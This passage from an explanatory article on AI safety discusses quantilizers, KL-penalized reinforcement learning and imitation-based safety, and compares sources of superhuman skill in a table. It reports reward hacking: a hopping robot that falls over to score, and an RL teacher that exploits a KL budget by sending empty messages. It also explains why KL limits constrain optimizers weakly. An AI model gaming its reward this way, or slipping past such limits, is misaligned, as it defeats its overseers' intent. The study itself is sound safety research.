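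He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, he gave the system a flawed score, which the reinforcement learning agents exploited. For example, the hopping robot's score rewarded leaning forward, and the agent got a high score by falling over. Quantilizers did better than these agents on the real goals of all three tasks. But only the most selective quantilizer, on the hopping robot, did substantially better than plain imitation, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

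The cap has to apply to whole runs. If the most likely move always has probability 0.5, greedy play at most doubles the probability of any move, which stays within the cap for q = 0.5. Over 40 moves, however, it makes one game 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely. Carey therefore treats an entire way of acting as a single choice when he applies the theory to tasks with many steps, and in his experiments he ranked complete recorded runs.

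The risk of disaster is similarly capped when a judge picks one of several answers from an exact imitator. If there are 16 answers, each has the same chance of being a disaster as a lone answer would, so whichever one the judge picks, a disaster is at most 16 times as likely. The safety margin therefore shrinks slowly as the number of answers grows.

A critic of quantilizers argued that they are about as good as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log2(1/q) bits, or about 20 bits when q is one in a million, and saw no benefit in them beyond that of restricting an AI's output. The comparison does show that more skill brings more risk. To get an act that people would take once in a trillion tries, q has to be about that small, and the quantilizer could then also cause any disaster that people would cause once in a trillion tries.

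### Optimizers that start from an imitator

Developers who improve a base model with rewards often add a penalty for moving too far from the original. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

ln(new model's probability / base model's probability)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best model under a KL penalty multiplies the base model's probability for each output by e^reward, with reward measured in nats, and then rescales. If one output's reward is 10 nats higher than another's, its probability relative to the other therefore rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This factor has no fixed cap because it grows with the difference in reward.

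The formula also shows how sharpening differs from training on results. The power distribution is the best model when the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the base model's probability, so sharpening rewards an act only for being likely under a model of people. Rare acts get the lowest reward and become rarer, whereas a reward for results can favor an act no matter how rarely people take it.

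Even with a perfect imitator, a limit on the KL divergence is a weak safeguard because it restricts only an average. Suppose people cause a disaster one time in a million, and the disaster earns the highest reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges from its base by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and can raise the disaster's probability to one in 100,000. An optimizer with the same 2.3 nats can make the disaster happen about 20% of the time by concentrating them on it. With 10 nats, it can do so about 76% of the time.

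*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when the base model has only learned to imitate a trusted person. The paper's theoretical imitator considers every possible explanation of the person's behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is "acts like a careful person". Another is "acts like a careful person until event E, then does whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, both fit the record equally well, and the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If the extra part takes 20 bits to write down, the second gets about a millionth of the first one's weight.

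When E, an event missing from the training data, happens, the imitator has to give reward-seeking behavior a probability of about one in a million, even though no person it learned from would act that way. An optimizer can then switch to that behavior for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats and continue it with almost no further penalty. More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly as the record grows. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions that appear nowhere in their enormous datasets.

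They also show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, even with a perfect copy of a trusted person as the base. Under such a limit, an optimizer makes only the highest-reward acts more likely. The bound in the previous sections allowed for a worst case in which all the shifted probability goes to a disaster. An optimizer produces that worst case if a disaster earns the highest reward, while an imitator that has only lost some scattered mistakes has no tendency toward it.

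To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model trained only on prediction, to play a student in written conversations. A copy of the same model played the teacher and learned by reinforcement learning. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive a separate program rated the reply. The teacher's behavior could diverge from Mixtral's only up to a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

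With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the program rated as neutral, worth 0.5, and keeping exchanges short left room for more of them. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations with those of the untrained Mixtral, it rated the untrained model better 84.7% of the time against the 10-nat teacher and 88.7% against the 20-nat one.

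A budget of 10 nats corresponds to an event that happens about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond with repeated silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you". The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from real people than from the model that was supposed to represent them. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty messages, so a small average penalty per word gives little protection.

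This is good evidence that a learned imitator can constrain an optimizer poorly, but weaker evidence about disasters. The silence was harmless, the reward was odd, and the experiment used a single base model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't test their claim that behavior with near-maximal reward tends to be simple, and that their theory describes an idealized predictor that nobody could build.

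One proposed solution is the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps every reasonably plausible explanation of the demonstrator and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the explanations differ, these probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given act. A limit on another policy's KL divergence from this imitator is then also a limit on that policy's divergence from the demonstrator. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but the proven limit on its own KL divergence from the demonstrator grows with the length of the run as t^(2/3), so a run eight times as long has a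 limit four times as high. Nobody knows how to build even an approximation of this imitator at the scale of a language model.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of some of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this, since they offer a route to "decently-superhuman" performance, not the best possible. Another reader suggested judging normality at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal both word by word and in summary. A silent teacher would fail that test, and perhaps so would 40 common moves in a row, but no one in the discussion had tried it.

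### The gains compared

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early proposal to train AI on models of people's preferences, attributed imitators' superhuman results mainly to doing what people do faster and more reliably. If speed and reliability were the only sources of extra skill, the safety case would be fairly strong, since neither requires the imitator to want anything that people don't. The table compares these two sources with the others, and with quantilizers and penalized reinforcement learning.

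| Source of the extra skill | How far it leaves human behavior | What it needs besides imitation | Whether the safety case carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact imitation) | Not at all where the data cover the situation | Nothing | Yes, if the demonstrators are safe |
| Averaging out mistakes in training | Drops irregular behavior and keeps shared habits | A learner that doesn't copy every detail | Mostly, unless people's restraint is as irregular as their slips |
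| Low temperature | Every step is common, but the whole run may be one that people almost never produce | A sampling setting | For harm that takes a rare act, but not for harm that builds up from common ones |
| Likelier whole answers | Makes answers that were already likely dominate | Extra computation | Much as for low temperature |
| Combining specialists | Each answer is one that some person would give, but nobody could give them all | Data in which the specialists stand out | For motives, but nobody has shown how people act with all these abilities at once |
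| Knowledge that no writer had | Can include answers that no person could give | Good prior assumptions and a prompt that brings the knowledge out | Weakly, because people's limits no longer protect anyone and a goal-directed predictor is more plausible |
| Speed and extra copies | Each run is human, but the amount of work isn't | Computing power and someone to choose among the results | For each run, but rare harms add up with the number of runs |
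| Amplification | Further with every round | People who can split up questions and combine answers | Only if every round preserves it, since shared errors carry over |
| Quantilizer | No run becomes more than 1/q times as likely | A score for results | In proportion to q, if the cap covers whole runs |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL limit | Up to the limit, in whatever direction the reward favors | A reward for results | Not reliably, especially when the base is itself a learned imitator |
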